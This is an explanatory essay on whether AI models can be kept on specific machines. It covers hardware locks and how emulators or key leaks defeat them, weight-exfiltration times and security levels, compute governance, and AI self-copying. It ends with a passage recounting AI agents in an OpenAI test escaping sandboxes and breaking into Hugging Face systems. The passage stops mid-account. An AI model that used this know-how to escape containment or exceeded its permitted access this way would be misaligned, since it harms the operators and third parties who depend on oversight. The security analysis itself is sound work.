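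The neuron from earlier, with inputs 3 and 4, weights 2 and −1, and a bias of 1, outputs 3. If compression changes the first weight from 2 to 2.4, the output becomes 3 × 2.4 − 4 + 1 = 4.2. An engine and a reference program that both use the compressed weight will produce 4.2, matching to many decimal places, but the output in the original model is still 3.

The developers didn't say which weights the reference program used, but the match is far too close for it to have plausibly used the original weights while the engine used the compressed ones. A user in the same discussion posted an AI-written code review that misses this point and cites a similar match with the reference as evidence that the compression does little harm.

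A 19.4 per cent weight error doesn't show how many more answers the model gets wrong, because some errors cancel out and others affect weights that matter little for a given task. Measuring the loss would require giving the original and compressed models the same tests, and the developers' announcement included no scores from such a comparison. Naming the capital of Italy is too easy to reveal much. Harder tasks can expose losses that simple ones miss, as tool use did with Woods's two-bit version of Qwen3.5-397B.

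## Can a model be locked to particular machines?

A developer can encrypt a model's weights with a key that exists only inside certain chips, so someone who copies the files can't use them without such a chip. The protection ends if the key or the decrypted weights leak, because the weights are ordinary numbers that work on any computer. Locks based on how a chip behaves, such as its speed or its rounding, are usually weaker, since other machines can often reproduce the behaviour.

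### What a program can learn about its machine

A program can try to identify the machine it is running on by executing an instruction that returns the processor's name, reading a serial number, listing the connected devices, or checking how a long sum rounds. Each check returns a string of bits, and an emulator can supply the same bits. The program's next step depends only on its state and its input, so if the emulator returns what the real machine would, the program behaves exactly as it would on that machine.

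Suppose a program reads the computer's serial number and stops unless the number is 4471. On any other computer, an emulator can return 4471 and the program will run. If the programmer adds a hundred more checks, the emulator has to return the expected values for those too.

Engineers design processors so that most differences between them don't affect programs. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (Lin, Pao and colleagues, 2026) describes a processor's instruction set as a contract between hardware and software. Intel and AMD processors differ internally but carry out the same x86 instructions, so the same program runs correctly on both, though at different speeds.

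A program can measure speed by reading the clock before and after a task. In an emulator, though, the emulator supplies those readings. An emulator that runs 20 times slower than the original can advance its clock at a twentieth of the normal rate, and every measurement made inside it will look normal. Only a clock that the emulator doesn't control will show the delay.

Checks of this kind protect AI models even less than they protect other software, because a thief who has the weights can replace the code containing the checks with a short program like llama2.c. An effective lock has to make the weights unusable without something the thief lacks, such as a secret stored in hardware. Speed checks can also help if someone outside the machine does the timing.

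### Timing checks

Attestation is a way for a machine to prove to someone else what software it is running. Martignoni, Paleari and Bruschi, in *Conqueror*, outline how timing can provide this proof:

1. An outside computer, the verifier, sends the machine an unpredictable number called a challenge.
2. Starting from that number, the machine computes a checksum, a value that depends on the software in its memory.
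3. The machine sends the checksum back.
4. The verifier rejects the machine if the checksum is wrong or arrives too late.

The challenge changes each time, so the machine can't compute the answer in advance. The checksum program also checks its own instructions. Someone who alters the software can still produce the right checksum, but needs extra instructions to hide the alteration. If the checksum repeats a loop of 20 instructions for 2 seconds, one extra instruction per loop adds about a tenth of a second. An emulator that needs 20 instructions for each original one would take 40 seconds.

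In 2005, Seshadri, Luk and colleagues built *Pioneer*, an early system of this kind that ran on an Intel Pentium IV Xeon processor without special security hardware. They used it to detect rootkits, malicious programs that hide inside an operating system. The checksum code has to be as fast as possible, because otherwise an attacker could write a faster version and use the time saved to hide the changes.

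*TrustCheckpoints* (2025) applies the idea to a common ARM processor. Its checksum covers the chip's 192 kilobytes of fast memory, so malicious code has to move to slower memory off the chip to survive the check, which causes a delay. The program goes through the memory 500 times in about 10 seconds, and the delays add up enough to reveal a single malicious instruction. *SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2022) provides software-based attestation for Nvidia's A100 GPU and is designed to work even if other code on the GPU and the main processor is malicious.

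A deadline is useful only if the verifier knows which hardware it is timing. In the example above, a processor 10 per cent faster than expected would finish the altered checksum in about 1.9 seconds and pass. The verifier also has to rule out help from a faster computer elsewhere on the network.

A company could send a model's weights, or the key to decrypt them, only to machines that pass a timing check. The check doesn't protect weights that are already on a thief's computer, because the thief has no reason to answer the challenge.

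### Keys inside the processor

A trusted execution environment is a processor feature that decrypts and runs code in a region that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. To use one as a lock, a company stores its model in encrypted form and releases the key only to a processor that can identify itself. The details vary, but a typical system works like this:

1. The chip maker puts a secret signing key in each processor.
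2. The processor loads the program that will run the model into the protected region and calculates a fingerprint of the program.
3. The processor signs the fingerprint with its secret key and sends it to the company.
4. The company checks the signature and the fingerprint. If both are right, it sends the key for the weights, encrypted so that only the protected region can read it.
5. The program decrypts the weights inside the region and runs the model.

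An emulator can carry out all of these steps except the signature, which requires the secret key. This is consistent with the processor being Turing-emulable, because an emulator needs a full description of the machine, which includes the key. In principle, a thief could try every possible key for the weights. But there are 2^256 possible 256-bit keys, and a computer that tried a trillion a second would need more than 10^57 years to try them all.

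The lock protects the weights only while they stay encrypted. The processor has to decrypt them to use them, unless it can compute on encrypted data, which is still too slow for large models. If someone gets the decrypted weights out of the protected region even once, every copy made from them will run without the key.

Trusted execution environments also need hardware support. *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues, 2024) compares ten AI chips and lists this support for only two, Nvidia's H100 and H200. *Toward Deployable Hardware Roots of Trust for Edge AI* (Li and Merchant, 2026) adds that on phones and similar devices, protected memory is limited and few current products protect their models this way.

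Martignoni and colleagues report that other researchers broke one of these protections, Pioneer, and Ivanov and colleagues note that attackers have extracted secrets embedded in hardware.

### Keys from manufacturing variations

Anyone who can open a device can try to extract a key from its permanent storage. A physical unclonable function, or PUF, derives the key from tiny differences between chips instead of storing it. Li and Merchant define a PUF as hardware whose response to an input is unique to the device, unpredictable and repeatable.

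The most common examples use SRAM, the fast memory built into processors. Each SRAM cell holds one bit. Manufacturing leaves most cells slightly lopsided, so each tends to start with the same value every time the power comes on. The starting pattern across thousands of cells identifies the chip. In the SRAM studies that Li and Merchant compare, two chips differ on average in 43 to 51 per cent of their bits, about as much as two random patterns would. Repeated readings of the same chip differ in less than 10 per cent of their bits.

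Even a 10 per cent error rate would ruin an encryption key, so the system has to correct the errors. Suppose a chip's first five cells start as 10110, and the manufacturer wants them to give a key bit of 1. It stores a helper string, 01001, which marks the cells to flip so that all five become 1. To recover the key bit later, the chip flips the marked cells and takes the majority:

| | Same chip, one cell wrong | Another chip |
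|---|---|---|
| Cells at start-up | 10100 | 00011 |
| After flipping the second and fifth | 11101 | 01010 |
| Majority | 1 | 0 |

The other chip gets each key bit wrong about half the time, so it has practically no chance of recovering a 256-bit key. The helper string can be public. It fits cells of 10110 with a key bit of 1 just as well as cells of 01001 with a key bit of 0, so if cells start as 0 and 1 equally often, the string reveals nothing about the key. Real systems correct errors more efficiently.

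In Hinton's mortal computation, a chip's physical variations affect every step of the network's work. A physical unclonable function (PUF) uses those variations only to produce a key. Once the chip has used the key to decrypt the weights, they are as easy to copy as any others.

Li and Merchant reviewed 37 PUFs, including one for a GPU, that need only software and therefore work on devices already in use. Programs can read SRAM start-up patterns only when the memory powers up, which makes the patterns awkward for unlocking a model later. Few studies have tested large numbers of devices, so it isn't clear how reliable the keys would be across millions of phones.

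### Networks trained around a key

Encryption scrambles a model after training, whereas a design called the Hardware Protected Neural Network uses a secret key during training. Clifford and colleagues explain that the resulting weights work properly only on hardware that has the same key.

For example, each bit of the key can determine whether the hardware reverses the sign of a neuron's total. The neuron used earlier, with inputs 3 and 4, weights 2 and −1, and a bias of 1, outputs 3. A locked version could have weights of −2 and 1 and a bias of −1, which give a total of −3. An authorised chip reverses the sign and outputs 3, while an ordinary chip replaces the negative total with 0. Errors like this throughout a network would make its answers meaningless.

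The thief can see all the weights but doesn't know which signs to reverse. An emulator that has the key can reverse them in software, so this lock also depends on keeping the key secret.

### Locks without special security hardware

Clifford and colleagues wanted cheaper locks that wouldn't need encryption hardware or stored keys. They assumed a thief who has the locked model's weights and design but no access to the authorised hardware. They studied two types of lock:

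- **Soft lock:** on unauthorised hardware, the model is much less accurate or much slower.
- **Hard lock:** on unauthorised hardware, the model does no better than random guessing.

In both cases, the model should be about as fast and accurate as before on authorised hardware.

One soft lock uses pruning, a way to shrink a model by setting some weights to zero. Some chips can skip the zeros and run the pruned model faster. The researchers trained models further so that they would work with one share of their weights removed, p₁, and fail with another, p₂. The training minimised

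error at p₁ + λ × (ε − error at p₂)²

where ε is the error the researchers wanted in the unauthorised setting, and λ sets how much the second part counts. They used 5 for ε and 1 for λ. With cross-entropy, a standard measure of error, guessing evenly between ten classes gives an error of about 2.3. An error of 5 corresponds to giving the right class a probability of less than 1 per cent, so the training pushed the models to be confidently wrong.

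The accuracy losses were large. ResNet18, a small image classifier, sorted photos from the CIFAR10 test set into ten classes with 93 per cent accuracy in the authorised setting. Removing a quarter or half of its weights reduced its accuracy to 10 per cent, the same as random guessing. Removing only 5 per cent reduced it from 89 to 22 per cent. Unlocked models generally lost far less accuracy when the researchers pruned them the same way, so the lock caused most of the loss. Results for the language model BERT varied more. On one task, a lock against removing 5 per cent of the weights reduced accuracy by only 15 percentage points.

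Another soft lock made models fail in a different number format. When the researchers converted a locked ResNet18 from 16-bit floating-point numbers to 8-bit whole numbers, its accuracy fell from 90 to 28 per cent. But the lock failed between two 8-bit formats, where the model was only 47 per cent accurate in the authorised format and switching reduced this by just 6 points. The researchers ran all these tests on one type of GPU, using software to imitate the different settings, so they didn't test how locked models behave on a range of real chips.

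A thief can avoid the loss of accuracy by emulating the authorised setting. The researchers measured the cost with OPT-2.7B, a language model with 2.7 billion weights, reading prompts on an Nvidia A6000 GPU:

| Feature | Tokens per second with the real feature | Tokens per second when emulated |
|---|---|---|
| Skipping zeros | 4,692 | 2,468 |
| 8-bit whole numbers | 3,505 | 1,865 |

Both slowdowns are a little under twofold, though for single matrix multiplications they were between 2.6 and 3.5 times. A twofold slowdown would matter to a company that sells a service, because it would need twice as many chips, but much less to someone who only wants the model's answers. People have run Kimi K3 on a laptop at about an eightieth of its data-centre speed. The test of skipping zeros also used a model with 99.5 per cent of its weights set to zero. Few models could stay useful with so many zeros,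 and with fewer to skip, the authorised chip would have less of an advantage.

The thief can also retrain the model for the unauthorised setting. For image models with a lock against removing half the weights, about five passes through the training data recovered most of the accuracy. With locks against removing 5 or 25 per cent, retrained models remained less accurate than an unlocked model in the same setting. A locked BERT recovered about as quickly as an ordinary BERT learned the same task. A less demanding attack also restored much of the accuracy in some cases. Retraining requires suitable data, which a thief may not have. The models tested are also tiny by current standards, so the results are weak evidence of how much retraining a locked model with a trillion weights would need.

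The hard locks scramble the weights with a fingerprint of the chip, which the authorised machine recomputes each time it loads the model. The researchers considered three fingerprints:

| Fingerprint | How a program gets it | Possible values | Which chips share it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | count the clock cycles a GPU takes for a long series of additions | at most 2^20, about a million | chips of the same family |
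| Rounding | collect the small errors in a series of calculations | depends on the calculations | the same GPU model with the same software version |
| SRAM start-up pattern | read the memory before anything is written to it | more than 2^256 | can be a single chip |

A ResNet18 kept its full accuracy of 95.4 per cent with the right fingerprint but scored 10 per cent with the wrong one. Unscrambling took 0.3 to 2.7 seconds and happened only when the model loaded, so it didn't slow down the answers.

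The fingerprint then acts as the key, but only the SRAM pattern makes a good key. Clifford and colleagues publish the clock fingerprints of eight devices, and anyone who buys the same type of GPU can measure its clock fingerprint. One processor could try all the million or so possible values on ResNet18 in four days to five weeks, depending on how the lock scrambles the weights. Rounding is also predictable. For example, Cankaya's emulator reproduces the arithmetic of four Nvidia chips on an ordinary processor.

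The scrambling method affects how long a thief needs to test each guess at the key. A trained network's weights usually cluster around zero, but standard encryption with a wrong key produces numbers spread evenly over the whole range, so a thief can spot wrong guesses quickly. The researchers therefore also tried shuffling the weights, which keeps the same numbers in a different order, and a form of encryption that produces plausible weights even when the key is wrong. With these methods, the thief has to run the model to test each guess. That takes longer for large models, but it doesn't protect a model whose fingerprint anyone can look up.

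Clifford and colleagues say that none of their locks provides security on its own, and that a knowledgeable attacker with enough effort and the right access could get around them. They intended the locks to supplement encryption and trusted execution environments.

### A model etched into a chip

Taalas, a Canadian company founded in 2023, builds a chip around one model instead of making general-purpose hardware. Bajic's *The path to ubiquitous AI* announced the company's first product, the HC1, in February 2026. The HC1's circuits contain the weights of Llama 3.1 8B, an 8-billion-weight model that Meta released in 2024. According to Taalas' *Products*, the chip measures 815 square millimetres and has 53 billion transistors.

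Taalas claims that the HC1 produces 17,000 tokens a second for each user. At that speed, a 500-token reply takes about 0.03 seconds and a million tokens take about a minute. heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* gives about 230 tokens a second for the same model on Nvidia's H200. heise's reporters saw almost 16,000 in Taalas's public demonstration, although nobody had yet published independent benchmarks.

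The HC1 is fast because memory bandwidth doesn't limit it. Even at three bits per weight, 8 billion weights take up 3 gigabytes. A conventional chip that read them once per token, at 17,000 tokens a second, would have to move 51 terabytes a second. The HC1 stores the weights next to the circuits that use them, so it doesn't have to fetch them from separate memory chips.

The chip can run only Llama 3.1 8B, apart from small adjustments that users can load on top of the built-in weights. The model isn't locked to the chip, since anyone can download its weights and run it on almost any computer. heise online notes that a compressed version runs, very slowly, on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small hobby computer. Bajic says Taalas chose the model partly because it was openly available. The version on the chip is slightly worse than the original because Taalas stored the weights in three and six bits.

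A company could instead etch a secret model into chips and keep no other copies of its weights. A thief with access to the chips' network would find no file of weights to copy, and would have to recover the weights from the physical circuits or train another model on the chips' answers. This would make copying harder, but the weights must exist as a file before anyone can build the chip, and the chip's design also contains them. The company would have to protect or destroy every copy, including any held by the manufacturer. Taalas doesn't present its chips as a security measure.

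Chips like this may become more common. Bajic says Taalas can turn a new model into a chip in two months and plans to do so with a frontier model. The chip maker AMD completed its purchase of Taalas for about $2.9 billion in November 2026, according to 박 (2026), *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략*. AMD plans to use the technology alongside its own GPUs.

### Hiding a model inside a program

Cryptographers have asked whether software alone could keep a model's weights secret from someone who runs it. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but is hard to understand. With perfect obfuscation, having the program's code would be no more useful than being able to send it inputs and see the outputs.

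If perfect obfuscation were possible, a company could use it to lock a model. The company could combine the weights with a check that accepts only inputs carrying its digital signature, then obfuscate the whole program. A thief could copy the program but couldn't extract the weights or remove the check.

In 2001 the computer scientist Boaz Barak and six colleagues proved that no general method can do this for every program. Their argument uses two programs with two long secret strings, a and b:

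- C outputs b if its input is a, and outputs 0 for anything else.
- D takes another program as its input and runs it on a. It outputs 1 if the result is b, and 0 otherwise.

Someone who has the code of C, however well obfuscated, can give it to D and get 1. Someone who can only send inputs to C and look at its outputs will see only 0 unless they guess a. They can't tell C from a program that always outputs 0, and they have no code to give to D. The code therefore always reveals something that the outputs don't. Barak and colleagues combined C and D into a single program, which no method can perfectly obfuscate. D works by running a program it receives as data, much as a universal machine does.

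The proof uses specially constructed programs, so it doesn't rule out hiding the weights of a particular neural network. Cryptographers have built a weaker form of obfuscation, called indistinguishability obfuscation, which guarantees that if two programs of the same size always give the same outputs, nobody can tell which of them an obfuscated version came from. In 2021 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai published a method for this based on well-studied mathematical assumptions. It is far too slow for a program as large as a language model, and it doesn't guarantee that the weights stay hidden.

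Obfuscation doesn't prevent copying either, because an obfuscated program is still a string of bits, and a copy works as well as the original.

### Quantum copy-protection

A quantum computer could, in theory, run programs that nobody can copy. In 2009 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson studied schemes in which a company supplies its program as a quantum state. The customer can use the state to run the program on any input, but can't turn it into two working copies.

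These schemes rely on the fact that no machine can copy an unknown quantum state. Suppose a machine copies a qubit correctly when it is 0, giving 00, and when it is 1, giving 11. Quantum mechanics then requires it to turn any combination of 0 and 1 into the same combination of 00 and 11. If the combination is equal, measuring the two output qubits always gives the same value for both. Two true copies would be independent, so measuring them would give 01 or 10 half the time.

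Aaronson pointed out that copy-protection can't work for a program whose behaviour the customer can learn from its outputs. The customer could run it until they worked out what it does, then write an ordinary program that does the same. He gave evidence that other programs could be protected, but his general result assumed everyone had access to an idealised quantum "black box" that nobody knows how to build. In 2021 Prabhanjan Ananth and Rolando La Placa showed that, under common cryptographic assumptions, some programs can't be copy-protected even though nobody can learn them from their outputs.

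For an AI model, the customer would need a quantum computer that could hold the protected state and use it to run the whole network without destroying the state. Existing quantum computers are far too small and error-prone for a model with billions of weights.

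## Does emulability mean an AI cannot be kept on specific machines?

Emulability means that other computers could run an AI, but only if they had a copy of it. A developer that guards its weights well can stop most thieves from copying a large model off its machines. Nobody can confine a model to specific machines once its weights are public. In other cases, containment depends on security, how much hardware the model needs, and who wants to run it.

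### The argument in full

People often make the case in one step: an AI is software, any computer can run software, so nobody can keep an AI on a chosen set of machines. Written out in full, the argument needs five premises:

1. The AI is Turing-emulable.
2. A copy of its weights can leave the machines its developer chose.
3. Other machines with enough storage are within reach.
4. The AI runs on those machines fast enough to matter.
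5. Someone, or the AI itself, starts the copy and keeps it running.

Emulability alone does not mean that an AI cannot be kept on specific machines. A bank's payroll program is as emulable as a language model, but copies of it don't spread to other people's computers, because the bank guards the files and few outsiders would want to run them.

Emulability means a developer can't rely on other computers being unable to run the model, unless it has a lock that depends on a secret key. The developer has to keep the weights from leaving its machines, or hope that whoever gets them lacks the hardware or the motive to use them.

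The claim that an AI cannot be kept on specific machines is also strong, because it requires the other premises to hold however hard the developer tries. The weaker claim that an AI might get out can be assessed with probabilities. Suppose a copy has a 10 per cent chance of leaving in a given year. If it leaves, it has a 90 per cent chance of reaching machines with enough storage, then an 80 per cent chance of running fast enough, then a 50 per cent chance that someone keeps it running. The chance that all four happen is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 3.6 per cent. Better security could halve the 10 per cent, and therefore the total, without making the AI any less emulable.

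An AI is no longer confined to specific machines once a thief has a copy and another machine that can run it. How much this matters depends on how fast the copy runs and how long it can keep running.

### How long does copying take?

Kimi K3's released files take up 1.42 terabytes. Transferring them takes about 32 hours at 100 megabits a second and 131 days at 1 megabit a second.

Smaller models move much faster. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), an article on Hugging Face's site, gives the sizes of several models that fit in a laptop's memory, including the last two in this table:

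| Files | Size | At 10 gigabits a second | At 100 megabits a second | At 1 megabit a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 as released | 1.42 TB | 19 minutes | 32 hours | 131 days |
| Kimi K3 with its experts at three bits | 982 GB | 13 minutes | 22 hours | 91 days |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, compressed | 80.8 GB | 65 seconds | 1.8 hours | 7.5 days |
| Qwen3.6 27B at four bits | 15 GB | 12 seconds | 20 minutes | 33 hours |

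A developer that can slow outgoing traffic to 1 megabit a second therefore has months to notice someone copying the largest model, but little more than a day for the smallest. The limit covers only the network, so an employee with access to the files and a pocket-sized drive that writes a gigabyte a second could copy all of Kimi K3 in 24 minutes and carry it out.

### How well do developers guard weights?

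*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the US research organisation RAND, explains why weights are the part of an AI most worth guarding. GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, and a thief who takes the weights gets the trained model without paying for the training. The thief then needs only computing power to run the model, which RAND estimated at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, and the model's design, which the thief might be able to work out from the structure of the weights.

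Weights are also easier to guard than the ideas behind them, because an engineer can memorise a model's design but not a terabyte of numbers. Most staff need only the model's answers, so a company can put the weights behind an interface that accepts prompts and returns text but has no command for returning the weights. The main difficulty, according to RAND, is that customers expect the model to be online all the time, so a company that sells access can't disconnect its machines.

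Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the study, counts 38 distinct ways an attacker could get at weights. The study sorts attackers into five groups and defines a level of security to match each:

| Security level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | amateurs |
| 2 | professionals looking for easy targets |
| 3 | criminal syndicates and insiders |
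| 4 | routine operations by the most capable states |
| 5 | those states' top-priority operations |

Outsiders can't easily tell which level a company has reached. In *Security*, an undated talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that companies don't state this publicly, and guessed that most leading developers were finishing level 2 and moving into level 3, with perhaps a few starting on level 4.

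Level 5 is further off. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, May 2026) is a first version of the level 5 requirements. It starts with the things that take years to arrange, such as buildings and hardware, so that developers could still reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029. If a state with the best cyber agencies made one model its top priority today, the developer would probably not be ready.

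Most large developers now promise some protection for their model weights. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the published policies of 12 companies and lists weight security as a common element. These policies are weak evidence of how hard the weights would be to steal, because they state what companies intend and differ in the level of security they set out.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it had put more than 100 security controls in place. For example, two people have to approve any access to the weights, and staff computers run only approved programs. Anthropic aimed these controls mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers, which is roughly level 3. It had also started to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, though it called these limits preliminary.

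Such limits can work because a model's weights are enormous compared with the text it writes. A token is about four bytes of text, so a service that sends a million tokens a second needs about 32 megabits a second for its replies. A thief who hid Kimi K3's weights in that traffic, using no more than 1 per cent of it to avoid notice, would need more than a year to copy them all.

The thief could instead save the model's answers and train another model to imitate them. A billion tokens of text take up only about 4 gigabytes and leave through the same channel as ordinary replies, so a limit designed to protect weights doesn't prevent this.

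A developer also has to know where its own copies are. In July 2026 OpenAI decided to lock down the weights of a family of internal research models and reported that it had done so by 23 July. It then found another version of the model that a few people were still using, and shut that down on 29 July. OpenAI later moved the family's weights to restricted storage, removed the copies it could find elsewhere and began changing the encryption keys. None of this suggests that anyone stole a copy, but a developer that overlooks one of its own copies would struggle to prove that no others exist.

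### Weights that are already public

The developer of an open-weight model such as Kimi K3 lets anyone download a copy. Programmers had Kimi K3 working on a laptop within days of its release. RAND points out that securing particular copies of a model has no value once the model is public. Even if the developer deletes its files and shuts down its servers, people who downloaded the model can still run it.

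A leak has the same effect as a release. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. Its examples are a Meta language model that appeared online in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral that followed in early 2024.

Copying a model's weights doesn't copy the protections a company adds around the model. Many companies use separate programs to check prompts and block dangerous requests, and whoever runs a copy can leave those programs out. Running a model without them can also help defenders. When AI agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, it wanted to analyse the attack with US commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the material because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face used an open Chinese model on its own machines instead, as Cybersecurity Dive reported.

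### Do powerful models need large data centres?

Some researchers hope to control AI through the computers it needs. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues argue that computing power is easier to govern than data or algorithms. Large data centres are hard to hide, and inspectors can count chips and estimate how many operations they perform. Suppliers and governments can deny chips to a buyer, and only a few companies make the most advanced chips or the equipment for producing them.

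If powerful AI can run only in such places, a thief would have almost nowhere to run a stolen copy. But the argument is much stronger for training a model than for running one. Training a model like Grok 4 could keep 100,000 fast chips busy for two months, and a project that size is hard to hide, but someone who steals a trained model doesn't need to train it. In the data-centre tests of Kimi K3, each graphics processor did enough work for about 32 users, so a single server with eight of them could serve about 250. Many universities and medium-sized companies own servers like that, and anyone with a credit card can rent one.

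The hardware needed for a given level of ability is also falling. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* asks which open-weight model was the best that would run on the most expensive MacBook Pro of its day. To qualify, a model had to fit in 128 gigabytes of memory after compression and generate at least 5 tokens a second. The scores come from an index by Artificial Analysis, a company that gives many models the same set of tests:

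| Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Llama 3 70B | 10 |
| October 2024 | Qwen 2.5 72B | 16 |
| March 2025 | Llama 3.3 70B | 14 |
| October 2025 | gpt-oss-120B | 33 |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 47 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from the models, since Apple didn't raise the laptop's maximum memory in those two years. Memory bandwidth rose by about half, from 400 to 614 gigabytes a second, which makes a model run faster but doesn't help it fit in memory.

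Mixture-of-experts designs, which use only some of a model's weights for each token, helped large models run faster on laptops. Llama 3 70B uses all its weights for every token. Even when they are compressed to four bits each, the computer has to read about 40 gigabytes per token, and a MacBook Pro could generate only 8 to 12 tokens a second with a model of that kind. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B has 117 billion weights but uses only 5.1 billion for each token, and it ran at 40 to 60 tokens a second. Better compression also helped by reducing the memory that models need. DeepSeek V4 Flash has 284 billion weights, and a programmer fitted them into 80.8 gigabytes by storing the experts at about two bits per weight and the more sensitive parts at eight.

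Better training also made small models more capable. Qwen3.6 27B scored 46, one point below DeepSeek V4 Flash, and takes up 15 gigabytes, so it doesn't need an expensive laptop. RAND assumed that the best models would keep growing, which would make theft easier to detect. That may still be true of the best models, but a thief in 2026 can get far more ability from 15 gigabytes than a thief in 2024 could from 40.

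The article describes its result as a doubling of intelligence every 10.7 months. The arithmetic is right, but a score of 20 on a set of tests doesn't mean twice the intelligence of a score of 10. The table also breaks the article's own rule for March 2025, when Qwen 2.5 72B was still available and had a higher score than the model listed. The scores are for the full-precision models, but the article estimates that compression to four bits lowers scores by 1 to 3 points and that the two-bit version of DeepSeek V4 Flash loses slightly more. The smaller Qwen model may well have been better on the laptop itself. These problems don't account for the rise in scores from 10 to more than 40.

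Similarly, the research organisation Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that one high-end gaming graphics card could run models that matched the world's best from a year or less earlier. It has also estimated that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only a few months. Developers can tune small models to do well on tests, so the lag could be longer in practical work.

Controls on computing power can still delay the spread of dangerous abilities. Konstantin Pilz, Heim and Nicholas Brown observed that better algorithms help everyone, including whoever has the most chips. Laptops become able to run what was once the best AI, while the largest data centres run something more capable. Dangerous abilities should therefore appear first in a few places that governments can watch, which gives society some time to prepare before they spread, perhaps about a year on Epoch AI's figures.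 But controlling data centres can't keep a particular set of weights from running on smaller machines.

### Could a human-level AI run on a home computer?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has claimed that a human-level AI could run on a home computer. He means a very efficient program that nobody has yet written, not Kimi K3 or any other existing model. If he is right, hundreds of millions of homes already have suitable machines, and no limit on data centres could remove them.

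Other writers have tried to estimate from the brain how much hardware a human-level AI would need. In his 2021 essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky objected that an AI would use its resources differently than the brain does. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would expect AI to have arrived when engineers first supplied a computer with 20 watts. This is a fair criticism of the estimates, but it doesn't show that a home computer is enough, because a program that works differently from a brain could need more hardware as easily as less.

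The best-known estimate comes from a 2020 report by Joseph Carlsmith for the foundation Open Philanthropy. He concluded that 10^15 operations a second would more likely than not be enough to do what a human brain does, given the right software. By that estimate, a computer that does 10 trillion operations a second would be 100 times too slow. But Carlsmith was very uncertain, and his main method gave a range from about 10^13, which a good laptop can reach, to 10^17.

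Memory could be a bigger obstacle. The brain has at least 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its neurons. If a program needed one byte for each, it would take up 100 terabytes, 70 times the size of Kimi K3. But much of the brain controls breathing, movement and so on, and a program might store the same knowledge more compactly. A 15-gigabyte model succeeded on tests that a 40-gigabyte model had failed two years earlier, which suggests that there was plenty of room for improvement but doesn't show where the improvement will stop.

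Even if Yudkowsky is right, his claim doesn't make an existing AI easier to move. Emulation reproduces a program as it is, with all its weights. A home computer can't run a model with trillions of weights at a useful speed, so a thief or the AI itself would have to make a smaller program with the same abilities. Turing's result about universal machines doesn't imply that such a program exists, and finding one could take as much computing power as training a large model.

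### Hardware that runs only proven programs

The physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro have proposed a stricter form of hardware control. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), they argue for chips that refuse to run a program unless it comes with a mathematical proof that it obeys certain rules. The process would work roughly like this:

1. People write the rules as exact statements. One rule might be that the program stops on a given date unless someone renews its licence.
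2. The developer finds a proof that the program obeys the rules.
3. The chip checks that each line of the proof follows from earlier ones.
4. If every line is correct, the chip runs the program.

Checking a proof is simple and mechanical, even if finding it took enormous effort. The checker doesn't have to trust whoever wrote the proof, because a mistake or a trick would show up as a line that doesn't follow. An untrusted AI could therefore write both the program and the proof.

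If every computer had a check in its chip or software that blocked stolen weights, a thief would have nowhere to run them. But billions of existing computers have no such check and can run any program that fits in their memory. A check in the chip is harder to remove than one in the software, but a thief can avoid it by using a chip that doesn't have one.

The older machines would eventually wear out, but until then they become more useful to a thief as models improve. A MacBook Pro from late 2023 has the same 128 gigabytes of memory as one from 2026, so it can hold DeepSeek V4 Flash, which scores almost five times as high as the best model it could run in May 2024. The proposal would be more effective in data centres, because only a few companies make the fastest chips and data centres replace them often. A thief might then have to choose between a new chip that blocks the model and an old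 one that runs it slowly.

The rules would have to cover data as well as programs. The short program llama2.c runs any model of the right design, so a proof about the program alone would leave the weights unchecked. The chip would need a proof about both together. Even setting aside the theoretical limits on such proofs, nobody knows how to prove much about what a large neural network will do.

### Who would keep a copy running?

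A copy of the weights on a drive does nothing by itself. Someone has to load it, connect it to any tools it needs, pay for electricity and restart it when it crashes. People routinely do all of this with models they have downloaded, so a human thief with suitable hardware can easily meet the last premise. A company or government that stole a model would presumably intend to use it.

An AI acting without human help would have a harder time, because it would need to get access to its own weights, find somewhere to send them, take control of suitable machines and keep control while their owners or the police tried to switch it off. The UK AI Security Institute has found that models have become much better at simplified versions of the tasks involved in copying themselves, but it cautions that success in a controlled test doesn't show they could do the same in real-world conditions.

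Where the copy runs also affects how easily it can be shut down. A rented server requires a paid account, which the provider can close, but no provider can intervene if the copy runs on a thief's own computer. An AI acting alone may find it easiest to persuade a person to help, which requires very little technical skill from the AI.

### The Hugging Face incident

An AI can also cause harm on other people's machines without copying itself there. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could break into software. It ran them as agents, which can use a computer and work through a long task on their own. Each agent had its own sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, with no direct internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents got around these restrictions and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and Hugging Face's.

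Agents reached the internet on 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July they ran their own code on 41 of the "workers" that process datasets for Hugging Face's site, obtained passwords and keys for several of its systems, and downloaded four private collections of code, according to OpenAI's technical report. OpenAI's security team noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day.

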